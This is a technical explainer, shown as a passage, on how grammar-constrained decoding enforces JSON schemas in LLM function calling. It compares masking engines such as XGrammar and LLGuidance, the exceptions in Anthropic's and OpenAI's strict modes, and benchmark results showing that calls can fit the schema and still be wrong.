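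Their corrected version has a proof of soundness (it allows only viable tokens) and completeness (it allows all of them). The proof assumes that every single character also exists as a token, so that the model can always spell out the rest of a legal text. It also assumes that whitespace can separate any two units of the grammar without changing the meaning, which may not hold for languages such as Python, where indentation matters. Bhat and colleagues verified these conditions for a small JSON grammar. They did not examine OpenAI's software, so the evidence for strict mode still comes from testing.

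At each step, at least one allowed token must also have a probability above zero, since Z_t would otherwise be zero. Nguyen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero, but rounding in a computer can.

Finally, the proof covers only outputs that reach the end marker. A refusal or a length limit can prevent that, and so can the model itself. Every additional letter inside the `location` string keeps the text viable, so the mask would allow the string to go on forever. Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who called this failure rarer but "more catastrophic" than an ordinary formatting error. The model can get stuck in a loop, printing legal text without ever closing the object. The developer may then wait a minute for the request to hit its token limit and pay for all the useless tokens. Sanders recommended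 leaving strict mode on in 99% of cases, but suggested turning it off for a really tricky schema if the developer prefers frequent failures that come back quickly.

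## XGrammar and the cost of checking every token

The slow line in the sampling loop behind strict mode is the one that finds the tokens the grammar allows. The obvious method is to try every token in the vocabulary at every step. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for this method on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For ordinary JSON, the checks took about 66 milliseconds per step, while the network needs 6.2 milliseconds per token on an Nvidia H100. At these rates, the network would take a third of a second to write a reply of 53 tokens, the average in the paper's serving tests, and the checks would add three and a half seconds.

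A mask depends only on the text written so far, so an ordinary processor can compute it while the graphics chip runs the network for the same step. Masking adds almost no delay as long as the processor finishes first. The Guidance developers estimate that the processor has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds, depending on the model's speed, the number of processor cores and how many replies the server is writing at once.

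### Tokens that cross a boundary

Suppose the model has written `{"location":"Paris` and the vocabulary includes the token `"}`. The quotation mark ends the string and the brace ends the object. This token is legal if `location` is the only required field. If the schema also requires `unit`, the token is illegal because it would close the object before `unit` is written. If the string were instead an item in a list of cities, the token would be illegal because a list has to end with a square bracket.

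The token `"}` ends a string and closes the object around it, so the engine has to check what surrounds the string, as well as the rule for strings, to determine whether the token is allowed. Tokens that extend past the end of a string are common in JSON. For example, Llama's tokenizer splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens, and one of them is `","`, which ends a value, separates two fields and opens the next field's name.

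### Outlines and the precomputed table

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, described the method behind the Outlines library, which stores a mask for each state of a finite-state machine before the reply begins. Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. The software tries each token from every state. The token `.2` works at the start and after whole digits, but not after a decimal point, since a number can't have two. `A` doesn't work anywhere. The result is a table:

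| State of the machine | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| start | `.`, `42`, `.2`, `1` |
| after whole digits | `.`, `42`, `.2`, `1` |
| after a decimal point, with or without further digits | `42`, `1` |

The average time to look up a mask doesn't grow with the vocabulary. At the time, the Guidance library rematched the whole output from the beginning for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at every step.

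The table takes time to build and memory to store, and, like any finite-state method, it can't cover unlimited nesting. Willard and Louf outlined an extension that also indexes the contents of the stack. According to *GRID* (2026), which compared several engines on database queries, current versions of Outlines pass context-free grammars to another engine, LLGuidance by default.

### XGrammar and the tokens it can settle in advance

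XGrammar also uses a table, but it stores only the results of token checks that don't depend on nesting. It turns each grammar rule into a small state machine and uses a stack to record where to continue when a rule ends. As the engine reads a token, it may enter a nested rule, advance within the current rule, or finish the rule and return to the one that contains it. It needs to look deeper into the stack only when it returns.

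For example, if the model is partway through a string and has written `"Par`, the grammar allows the token `is` however deeply the string is nested, so XGrammar can store that answer. But `"}` ends the string and closes an object, so XGrammar has to check it against the stack while the model is writing. With Llama 3.1 and a general JSON grammar, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens need this check.

Dong and colleagues cut the number of tokens that must be checked against the stack to 120 by working out in advance what can follow each rule. After a string, JSON allows only white space and a few punctuation marks, so the engine can reject a token such as `"a` without checking the stack. It sorts the remaining tokens alphabetically, so after checking `read`, it can test `ready` by reading one more letter.

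XGrammar saves memory by leaving out the longest list of tokens at each position. Inside a string, for example, nearly every token is legal, so it stores the exceptions. This reduced the memory needed for JSON from 160 megabytes to 0.46.

Together, these changes cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018. Simplifying the machines cut it to 38 milliseconds, and storing answers then cut it to 0.15. On a desktop with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X processor and an Nvidia RTX 4090, XGrammar took under 0.04 milliseconds per token for JSON schemas, up to three times as fast as the fastest of three rivals (Outlines, llama.cpp and lm-format-enforcer). For JSON with unlimited nesting, it was over 100 times as fast. On the H100 server, turning XGrammar on raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single reply, and from 9.0 to 9.2 for 16 replies at once.

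### LLGuidance and the search at each step

LLGuidance, the engine OpenAI adopted for Structured Outputs, does almost no preparation. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the grammar allows only digits and the vocabulary contains `1`, `10`, `103`, `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2`. The engine accepts `1`, `10` and `103`. When it rejects the `e` in `1e`, it skips the rest of that branch, including `1e1` and `1e2`.

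It also divides the grammar into two layers, as compilers have done since the 1970s. A fast layer recognises units such as strings and numbers, and a slower parser checks how they fit together. The parser is needed for only 0.1 to 1 percent of tokens.

Skipping branches doesn't help inside a string, where almost every token is legal. LLGuidance therefore sorts the vocabulary into groups in advance, such as all tokens of up to ten characters that need no special treatment in JSON. If the current rule allows a whole group, the engine adds it to the mask in one operation.

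llguidance's developers report an average of about 0.05 milliseconds per mask on a benchmark of about two million masks. About 45% of the masks allowed at most 2% of the vocabulary, which suits the tree, and for another 54% the engine could use a ready-made group of tokens. The remaining 1.6% took up 24% of the total time. In the documentation for version 1.7.5, the developers note that a mask may take over a millisecond and recommend computing it on a background thread.

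### Preparation time and time per token

XGrammar's stored answers save time overall when many replies use the same grammar. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compared the engines on lists of permitted names similar to tool names. For 10,000 names, XGrammar took 239 milliseconds to prepare and about 6 microseconds (millionths of a second) to produce each mask. LLGuidance took 24 milliseconds and 141 microseconds. XGrammar would therefore have to produce about 1,600 masks to make up for its slower start, but a typical name takes only 5 to 10.

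This was a problem for agents, whose lists of functions often change between requests. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammars were repeated, but 95.6% of their smaller parts were. XGrammar-2 stores these parts separately and prepares most of them only when a reply reaches them.

Putting off the work makes each mask slower to compute. In a test on real schemas, it cut preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the average time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Reusing parts and handling repeated elements more compactly reduced preparation to 5 milliseconds and the average time per mask to 126 microseconds.

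On an AMD EPYC 9654 processor, XGrammar-2 prepared function-calling grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while XGrammar 0.1.19 took more than 1,000 milliseconds. LLGuidance 1.2.0 took about 250 microseconds per token with OpenAI's Harmony format and over 1,000 microseconds with Llama's. These are the XGrammar team's own measurements, but *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), a paper on harder grammars, describes XGrammar-2's overhead on JSON schemas as negligible.

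Computing masks for more complex languages can still be slow. When *GRID* tested XGrammar 0.2.3 on a grammar for part of the database language SQL, on a machine with an H100, the median mask took 0.6 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 32 milliseconds. A slow mask can hold up every reply in the same batch. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes working out in advance exactly which stacks would accept each token, so that one reading of the stack gives the whole mask. It reports computing masks up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas and up to 700 times faster for programming languages, although preparing a complex grammar can take a long time.

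A fast mask can also be wrong. In *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, Picard tested XGrammar 0.1.32, LLGuidance 1.6.1 and dotjson, which Picard's own company, .txt, makes. When the engines disagreed about a token, Picard let an engine that accepted it finish the text, then checked the result with a standard validator. XGrammar allowed 3.4 million tokens that it should have blocked, and LLGuidance blocked 1.5 million that it should have allowed. Dotjson had no proven errors.

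The test covered about 432,000 positions and a vocabulary of roughly 151,000 tokens, which makes about 65 billion decisions, so the error rates are tiny. But a single wrongly blocked token can spoil a reply if it is the one the model was about to write. The method also can't detect a mistake that all three engines share, so dotjson's count of zero errors doesn't prove that it made none.

### A constraint that starts partway through a reply

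When `tool_choice` is `auto`, the model may answer in plain text, so the mask can't require an opening brace as the first token. XGrammar handles this with structural tags, which describe which parts of a reply are constrained and which are free.

Suppose a model's format opens a call with `[call:`, followed by the function's name and a bracket, and closes it with `[end]`. (Real markers differ from model to model.) The developer offers two functions, `get_weather` and `get_time`. A reply might then go through these stages:

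| Latest text | What the mask allows next |
|---|---|
| `I'll look that up.` | almost any token |
| `[call:` | only `get_weather]` or `get_time]` |
| `get_weather]` | JSON that fits the schema of `get_weather` |
| `{"city":"Paris"}` | only `[end]` |
| `[end]` | almost any token |

The opening marker triggers the constraint. Before it appears, the engine follows the text but blocks almost nothing, and the model can finish its answer without calling a function. After the marker, the model can't invent a function name, and the name it writes determines which schema applies. The closing marker ends the constraint, and the model can then write more text or another call.

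The model's ordinary probabilities therefore still determine whether it calls a function and how it spells the trigger. If the model writes `[cal:` by mistake, the constraint never starts, and the host receives text that only resembles a call.

XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* shows how to reproduce the providers' settings. Free text followed by optional calls gives `auto`, and a layout with no free text gives `required`. Stopping after the first call is equivalent to turning off parallel calls. A developer can also let the model reason in free text before the answer and limit that reasoning to, say, 256 tokens.

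With dozens of functions, the engine has to look for many markers at once, which XGrammar-2 does with a standard algorithm for multi-string search. With 100 markers, it prepared the constraint almost eight times as fast as when the same logic was written as an ordinary grammar. *XGrammar-2* (2026), the release announcement from MLC, the project behind the engine, lists ready-made tags for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.6 and gpt-oss. The serving programs SGLang, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM use XGrammar to offer strict function calling with open models.

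The engine still needs every function's schema before the reply begins. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) covers the case where new rules arrive after the model has written part of its output.

### Models that do not write from left to right

All these methods assume that the text before the next token is already fixed. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions and fills in several at each step, in an order that can vary.

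Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, use a two-character number to illustrate the problem. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a mask has to allow the decimal point in either position. If the model fills both positions at once, it may put a point in each and produce `..`, which is not a number. If `1` and `.` were equally likely in each position, this would happen a quarter of the time.

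Their method works on whole sequences. In this example it removes `..` and gives `11`, `1.` and `.1` a probability of one third each. Real outputs have too many possible sequences to list, so the method represents the constraint as a finite-state machine. It works backwards from the last position to calculate the total probability of all valid endings from each state, then uses these totals to pick a valid sequence with the right probability.

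Going through the positions one by one is slow on a graphics chip. A faster version first picks the machine's state at the middle of the text. It can then work on the two halves in parallel, dividing each half in the same way. For 256 positions, this takes about 8 rounds instead of 256.

Dang and Ermon tested two open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. These are the results for JSON calls on the part of the test called "live":

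| Model and sampling | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, most likely tokens | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Dream-7B, random sampling | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, most likely tokens | 59.6% | 65.6% |
| LLaDA-8B, random sampling | 56.6% | 63.3% |

The largest gain came where the fewest calls had fit the schema without the constraint. With random sampling, only 31% of Dream's unconstrained calls fit, and the constraint raised this to 100%. Even in the best Dream result in the table, 28.5% of calls were still wrong. On an Nvidia A6000, the faster version added 4% to the time per request, while the position-by-position version more than doubled it.

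The method can't handle unlimited nesting, and it requires fields to appear in a fixed order. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite-state machine that allows any order may need at least 2^k states for k required fields, or 1,024 for ten, because it has to track which fields the model has already written. XGrammar has an option that allows any order, but it avoids these extra states by no longer tracking which fields appear, so an object with `location` twice and no `unit` would pass.

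A fixed field order can block valid calls that a diffusion model would otherwise have written. DConstrain tracks which fields the model has already written, so it can allow any order and still enforce the schema. On BFCL, DiffusionGemma's accuracy rose from 37% with a fixed order to 82% with any order.

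## Anthropic's strict tool use and the documented exceptions to the guarantee

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API can't choose the masking engine or inspect its masks, so they have to rely on Anthropic's guarantees. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, setting `strict: true` on a tool guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the name belongs to a tool in the request or to a server-run tool. Anthropic adds that there is "No need to validate and retry tool calls".

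That wording comes from a version whose examples use Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic still promises "No retries needed for schema violations" in its guide to structured outputs, which covers newer models such as Opus 5.5, but the guide also describes three cases where the output may not match the schema.

The guarantee covers only the tools that a developer marks as strict. Developers can also attach a schema to Claude's final answer, but that schema does not apply to Claude's tool calls.

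### Refusals and cut-off replies

Claude can refuse a request for safety reasons even when a schema is in force, and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. The reply has the stop reason `refusal`, but its status code is still 200, the usual HTTP code for success, and Anthropic bills for the tokens. A host that checks only the status code would pass the refusal to its JSON parser.

Anthropic warns that the schema itself may trigger a refusal if it includes a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

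The second exception is a reply cut off at the token limit, which has the stop reason `max_tokens`. The host might receive only `{"location":"San Fran`, which an ordinary JSON parser will reject because the object has no closing brace. Anthropic advises retrying with a higher limit, so some retries are still necessary.

OpenAI documents the same two exceptions. It puts refusals in a separate `refusal` field, and its Responses interface marks a cut-off reply as `incomplete`.

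### Capital letters in enum values

The third exception produces no warning. Claude may return an enum value whose capitalisation differs from the schema, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. In Anthropic's example, the schema allows these three values:

```json
["Conversation Topic 1", "Conversation Topic 2", "Conversation topic 3"]
```

Claude may return `Conversation Topic 3`, with a capital T, although that string isn't in the schema's list of allowed values. The reply ends normally, without an error or a special stop reason. This can happen in strict tool calls as well as in ordinary replies.

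Suppose a shop has a function that sends complaints to one of three queues, `Refunds`, `Late delivery` and `Damaged item`. Claude picks the right queue but writes `Late Delivery`, with a capital D. The JSON parser accepts the call, but if the host looks up the queue by its exact name, the lookup fails. If the host sends unknown names to a general inbox, the complaint goes to the wrong place, possibly without anyone noticing.

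So this function still needs validation, despite the advice that it's unnecessary. A standard validator would catch the error, since JSON Schema compares strings exactly. The host can then correct the value itself, which is better than retrying. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing enum values and avoiding values that differ only in capitalisation. If an enum contained both `Polish` and `polish`, the host couldn't tell the language from the verb.

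The proof that masking gives valid output assumes that the grammar permits only what the schema permits, but Anthropic's grammar apparently also permits capitalization that the schema doesn't. If a function's arguments are numbers, free text and one-word lower-case enums, the advice to skip validation is reasonable once the host has checked the stop reason. But validation takes very little computation compared with a model request, and Anthropic's Python helper for structured replies validates each reply before returning it.

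Amazon also offers Claude with enforced schemas on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* says the feature "Removes the need for custom parsing and validation logic" and doesn't mention capitalisation. Developers who use Claude there would still be wise to ignore case when comparing enum values.

### Which schemas the providers accept

Both providers enforce only part of JSON Schema, and they chose different parts:

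| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric bounds | rejects | supports |
| Recursive schemas | rejects | supports |
| Minimum or maximum string length | rejects | unclear |
| Number of items in a list | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | minimum and maximum |
| Optional fields | up to 24 per request | every field must be required |
| Fields the schema doesn't list | must be forbidden | must be forbidden |

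The entry is "unclear" because OpenAI's guide leaves string length out of its list of supported rules, but also lists it among the rules that fine-tuned models in particular don't support.

Enforcing a numeric bound means blocking any digit that would take the number out of range. One of OpenAI's examples limits a temperature to between -130 and 130. Leaving exponents aside, the only digit the model can write directly after `13` is `0`.

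Anthropic returns an error if a schema contains a rule it doesn't support, but developers can often express the rule another way. Anthropic's flight-booking example limits the number of passengers with an enum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, which has the same effect as a minimum and a maximum. Anthropic also supports simple patterns for strings, so `^[A-Z]{3}$` can require a three-letter currency code. For a recursive structure, such as a comment with replies, a developer can write out a fixed number of levels.

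Anthropic's Python and Java libraries handle unsupported rules differently. The Python helper transforms the schema before sending it and validates the reply afterwards, so the program may check a rule in the developer's own data type only after generation, without a mask enforcing it during generation. The Java library's local check rejects unsupported rules, although developers can turn the check off.

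### Limits on complexity

Anthropic also limits each request to 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters with union types (those that accept more than one type). The limits apply to the total across all strict schemas in the request, so four strict tools with six optional parameters each reach the optional-parameter limit. Tools without `strict: true` don't count toward these limits.

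A schema that satisfies these limits can still fail, because Anthropic also sets limits on the size of the compiled grammar. A request that exceeds them gets the error "Schema is too complex for compilation". Anthropic also stops any compilation that takes longer than 180 seconds.

Optional fields add complexity quickly because each one doubles the number of field combinations a valid object can have. If the weather function requires `location` and has optional `unit` and `days` fields, a valid object can contain the location alone, the location with either optional field, or all three, which makes four combinations. A third optional field raises the total to eight, and 24 optional fields raise it to 16,777,216.

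According to Anthropic, each optional parameter "roughly doubles a portion of the grammar's state space". This probably has to do with how Anthropic's compiler builds the grammar, because a grammar doesn't have to list every combination of optional fields. Claude writes the required fields first and then the optional ones in the schema's order, so a grammar could in principle treat each optional field as one piece that the model may skip.

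OpenAI avoids the problem by requiring every field. A developer who wants an optional field lets its value be `null`, and the model writes `"unit": null` when it has nothing to put there. This is less useful with Claude because a field that can be a string or `null` has a union type, so it counts towards the limit of 16 instead of the limit of 24. Anthropic suggests making the field required and having Claude write the default value, such as `celsius`.

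Its first suggestion is to reserve strict mode for tools where a bad call would cause real problems. An agent with 60 tools would have to leave strict mode off for at least 40 of them in any one request.

OpenAI's limits are much higher. A schema can have up to 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values. The nesting limit applies to the schema as written, so a recursive schema with only a few levels can describe much deeper output.

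### When OpenAI leaves a call unenforced

If a developer sets `strict` to `true` and the schema breaks one of OpenAI's rules, the service rejects the request with a message identifying what is missing. If the developer leaves the setting out and OpenAI's Responses interface can't convert the schema, it falls back to unenforced calls, and the response shows `strict: false` for that tool.

Suppose a function saves a photo with any labels the user likes, such as `"camera": "Leica"` or `"mood": "gloomy"`. The developer can't list the field names in advance, and strict mode doesn't allow unlisted fields, so this function would probably fall back to unenforced calls. The application would keep working, and the developer might not notice the problem until a malformed call weeks later. If the developer explicitly sets `strict` to `true`, they get an error immediately instead.

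The obvious way to convert an optional field is to make it required and let it be `null`. Even if the conversion succeeds, the host should then be prepared to receive `null` where it expected no field.

### The `null` that the enum rules out

OpenAI's example of an optional field doesn't work as intended under the JSON Schema standard. Both of its guides include a version of this definition:

```json
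"units": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]
}
```

The first line allows `null`. Under the standard, however, a value has to satisfy every keyword separately, and `enum` accepts only values in its list:

| Value | `type` | `enum` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"celsius"` | passes | passes | valid |
| `"kelvin"` | passes | fails | invalid |
| `null` | passes | fails | invalid |

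An engine that follows the standard would block `null`, so the model would have to choose a unit even if the user hadn't mentioned one. An engine that allows `null` here would produce a call that a standard validator rejects. The developer can avoid both problems by adding `null` to the list:

```json
"units": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit", null]
}
```

### Parallel calls

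When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024, it warned that the feature was incompatible with parallel function calls. If the model wrote several calls in one turn, they might not match their schemas, so OpenAI told developers to turn parallel calls off.

The current guide limits this exception to fine-tuned models. If such a model calls several functions in one turn, OpenAI disables strict mode for those calls. A fine-tuned model that calls a weather function for both Paris and Bogotá in one turn could therefore write two calls that aren't held to the schema. Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to `false` keeps strict mode on but requires an extra round trip.

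### Stored schemas and private data

Anthropic stores each compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, while AWS Bedrock counts the 24 hours from first access. An application that makes a request every hour could therefore keep the same grammar indefinitely on Anthropic's service, but on Bedrock the stored copy would expire each day. On Anthropic's service, changing a schema's structure requires recompiling the grammar, but changing only a name or description doesn't. AWS says a new schema may take up to a few minutes to compile.

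Stored schemas also affect privacy. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, under which it doesn't keep their prompts or responses after answering. The schema is an exception and may stay in the cache for up to 24 hours. Anthropic therefore tells customers who handle American medical records not to put patient information in a schema.

It is easy to put sensitive data in a schema by mistake. A clinic that wants Claude to match a message to one of today's patients might list the patients' names in an enum, so that Claude can't invent one. The names would then be part of the schema, which doesn't have the protections that apply to prompts. The clinic could instead list arbitrary codes in the enum and say in the prompt which patient each code stands for.

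OpenAI has a similar exception for fine-tuned models. It caches their schemas, which are not eligible for zero data retention.

### JSONSchemaBench

In January 2025, Geng and colleagues measured how often engines work on the schemas that people actually write, which published lists of supported features don't show. They used JSONSchemaBench, a collection of 9,558 schemas from function definitions, public GitHub projects, server configuration files, The Washington Post's publishing system and other sources.

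The test covered six systems: Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines, XGrammar, OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The four open-source engines ran with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which wrote one output for each schema. An engine failed on a schema if either compiling it or producing the output took more than 40 seconds. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of schemas that the system accepted, and the second is the share for which it produced a valid output.

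| System | Function definitions | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without constraint | 100% / 90% | 100% / 65% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 90% / 86% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 85% / 75% | 61% / 39% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 86% / 59% | 47% / 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 91% / 79% | 69% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 30% / 29% | 9% / 9% |
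| Gemini | 86% / 86% | 8% / 7% | under 1% |

OpenAI and Gemini used their own models, so their second figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, Google had clearly made the same cautious choice as OpenAI. Outlines, by contrast, accepted nearly half of the largest schemas but produced a valid output for only 3% of them, mainly because it ran out of time.

Function definitions were by far the easiest group. Even without constraints, a small model's output matched 90% of them, and the open-source engines added between three and six percentage points. The alarming figures in the last column are therefore a poor guide to how a simple function, such as a weather lookup with two fields, would perform.

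Enforcing the schema with Guidance also made generation faster. With function definitions, the median time per token was 6.4 milliseconds, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a required field's name, Guidance adds it without running the model.

OpenAI has since added support for numeric bounds and list lengths, which Geng and colleagues listed as unsupported at the time.

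### Blocking valid output and allowing invalid output

Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks output the schema allows, and under-constrained if it allows output the schema forbids. With the weather schema, an over-constrained engine might block `fahrenheit`, and an under-constrained one might allow `kelvin`.

If the engine wrongly allows `kelvin`, the model may still write `celsius`, and the host can catch the error with a validator if it doesn't. If the engine wrongly blocks `fahrenheit`, the model has to write `celsius` even when the user asked for Fahrenheit, and a validator can't catch the error because the call is valid.

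This second error can't show up in the table, which records only whether one output was valid. An engine that allowed only `{"location":"Boston","unit":"celsius"}` would get a perfect score on the weather schema.

Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite to check whether constrained decoding engines allow invalid documents or block valid ones. XGrammar allowed invalid documents in most of the 43 categories and blocked valid ones in 5. Guidance blocked valid documents in 7 categories. llama.cpp blocked valid documents in 18 categories and allowed invalid ones in 7, while Outlines blocked valid documents in 16 and allowed invalid ones in 8.

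A newer comparison from July 2026 shows a similar pattern. *GRID* ran its own engine, also called GRID, against llguidance and XGrammar on 315 schemas, using a test from the JSONSchemaBench project:

| Engine | Schemas rejected | Errors blocking valid documents | Errors allowing invalid documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| llguidance | 62 | 3 | 0 |
| XGrammar | 0 | 27 | 37 |
| GRID | 79 | 0 | 68 |

llguidance, the engine OpenAI uses, rejected about a fifth of the schemas but never allowed an invalid document. XGrammar accepted every schema and made errors of both kinds. GRID's 68 errors came from limits on values that it deliberately ignores. The numbers come from the developers of one of the three engines, but they don't flatter it.

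Function definitions were still easier than other schemas when Cao and colleagues tested diffusion models in October 2026. On schemas that both of the engines they compared could handle, the model LLaDA2.2 produced valid output without any constraint in 95% of function-calling cases but only 74% of JSONSchemaBench cases. With either engine, its output was valid in 100% of cases from both sets.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* questions whether masking is the best approach for difficult schemas. Its method lets the model write freely, checks the output with a validator, and returns any errors to the model for another try. On the same number of real schemas as in JSONSchemaBench, this method succeeded for 95%, while some popular masking engines succeeded for as little as 50%. A validator can check rules that a context-free grammar generally can't express, such as requiring every item in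 a list to be different.

The checking typically added one to three seconds per schema, which is a long time for an agent that makes dozens of calls. It also offers no guarantee and still failed on about one schema in 20. The two methods can be combined, with the provider enforcing the rules it supports and the host checking the reply against the full schema and sending back any errors.

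## Experiments on calls that fit the schema and are still wrong

In Anthropic's booking example, strict mode rules out `"two"` and `"2"` as passenger counts, but this doesn't support Anthropic's claim that "the response always contains `passengers: 2`". An integer type also permits 3, so a call could satisfy the schema and still book three seats for two people.

A schema-valid call can go wrong in at least four ways. Suppose a travel app offers one function for flights and another for hotels, and the flight function requires a passenger count:

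| Error | What the user asks | Schema-valid call |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | a hotel in Tokyo from June 1 | flight search, Tokyo, June 1, 1 passenger |
| Wrong value | flights to Tokyo on June 1 for two | flight search, Tokyo, June 1, 3 passengers |
| Unneeded call | what a layover is | flight search, Tokyo, June 1, 1 passenger |
| Invented value | flights to Tokyo on June 1 | flight search, Tokyo, June 1, 1 passenger |

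In the last row, the user never gave a number, but the schema required one. Even if the network gives `"unknown"` a high probability, the mask blocks the quotation mark and the sampler has to pick a digit, much as it had to pick celsius for the user who wanted kelvin.

A validator passes all four calls. Measuring these errors therefore takes a test whose right answers somebody has worked out in advance.

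### How a benchmark scores a call

BFCL, the leaderboard on which Dang and Ermon tested their diffusion models, is the standard test of this kind. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built it from functions and prompts that experts and users supplied, as they describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. In one item, which Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces, a user playing a game with a die that shows six 60% of the time asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function called `calc_binomial_probability`, and the right call has 20 trials, 5 successes and a probability of 0.6. A schema that requires two integers and a number would also accept 5 trials and 20 successes, or a probability of 1/6, which would be correct for an ordinary die.

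For single-turn tasks, the scoring software parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that separates the function's name from each argument, and compares it with a reference. *Notation Matters* (2026) notes that this comparison is deterministic and needs no second model as a judge. *UniACE* (2026) restates the rule that the function's name and the argument names must match exactly, including capital letters. The reference can list several acceptable values for an argument, such as "NYC" and "New York", but the whole call fails if any argument is wrong.

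The current version, BFCL v4, also tests whether a model can recognize when not to call a function. *bfcl v4*, from the documentation of the testing tool EvalScope, lists 5,106 samples. In 1,124 of them, or 22%, none of the available functions is relevant, and a model passes by not calling any. Some of the longer conversations leave out a function or parameter that the task needs.

Current models do very well on the simplest tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (October 2026) notes that a model can score close to the maximum on BFCL's "non-live" categories, which are single-turn tasks with curated functions, and still fail multi-turn tasks. But even single calls go wrong fairly often when the model has to choose between functions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026) tested 14 models on BFCL v4, once with JSON calls and once with calls written as short programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra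 each scored 10.6 percentage points higher with programs, so they must have failed at least 10.6% of the tasks with JSON. In the "live multiple" category, where the model has to pick one of several user-contributed functions, the average gain was 10 points, so the average JSON failure rate there was at least 10%.

These figures may include some malformed calls, but in Dang and Ermon's test, the 31% of constrained calls that Dream-7B got wrong with random sampling all fit the schema.

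*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) shows the same pattern outside BFCL. In October it compared six models in a healthcare assistant and found that nearly all produced well-formed calls, but that they differed in how often they chose the right function and arguments. On joint goal accuracy, which normally requires both to be right, scores ranged from 72.0% for Kimi to 89.8% for a version of Gemma, with GPT at 79.0% and Gemini at 86.9%. Kimi came last on every measure except the one for the 23 requests that needed no tool, where it never made a call and Gemini got four wrong. A model that readily declines to call tools will do well on such requests, so a score for declining means little without the score for calling.

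### Real functions, wrong choice

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) separated calls to invented functions from wrong choices among real ones. Qi used 200 tasks from version 3 of BFCL, each with two to four functions, and mainly tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models, which makes their errors easy to count.

When the 1.5B model answered immediately, it got 44% of the tasks right. It chose the wrong real function in 30.5%, chose the right function but wrote wrong arguments in 19.5%, invented a function in 3%, and produced no readable JSON in another 3%. A constraint that only blocks invented names therefore addresses the errors in only 3% of the tasks.

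Qi tried such a constraint anyway. The software calculated the probability the model assigned to each candidate function name and inserted the most probable one in the call. The model then wrote the arguments without constraint. Qi also tried changing only the prompt, so that the model first had to complete the line `Function:` and then list the key arguments before writing any JSON. This routing step took at most 30 tokens.

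| Condition | 1.5B correct | 7B correct | Wrong real function, 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, free | 44.0% | 40.5% | 30.5% / 16.0% |
| Immediate answer, constrained name | 47.5% | 58.5% | 24.5% / 9.5% |
| 32 tokens of reasoning, free | 64.0% | 82.5% | 1.5% / under 1% |
| 32 tokens of reasoning, constrained name | 62.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% / 0% |
| Routing step | 64.0% | 83.0% | 0% / 0% |

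When the models answered immediately, the constraint eliminated invented function names, but the 1.5B model still chose the wrong real function in about a quarter of the tasks. A little reasoning before the answer improved the choice of function far more than the constraint did, whether or not the two were combined. With reasoning, the 1.5B model's argument errors rose from 19.5% to 32%, because it now reached the arguments in tasks that it would previously have failed on the name.

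Too much reasoning undid the benefit. With 256 tokens of reasoning, the unconstrained 1.5B model's accuracy fell to 25%, and in one weather task it called `photosynthesis.process`, which was not on the list. Constraining the function names raised accuracy to 58% and eliminated wrong choices of function. The constraint therefore helped the model choose only a little when it hadn't reasoned about the request, but a lot when its reasoning had strayed from the request.

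The gap of almost 20 points between the routing step and the constraint on the 7B model needs careful interpretation, even though it looks like a strong argument against constraints.

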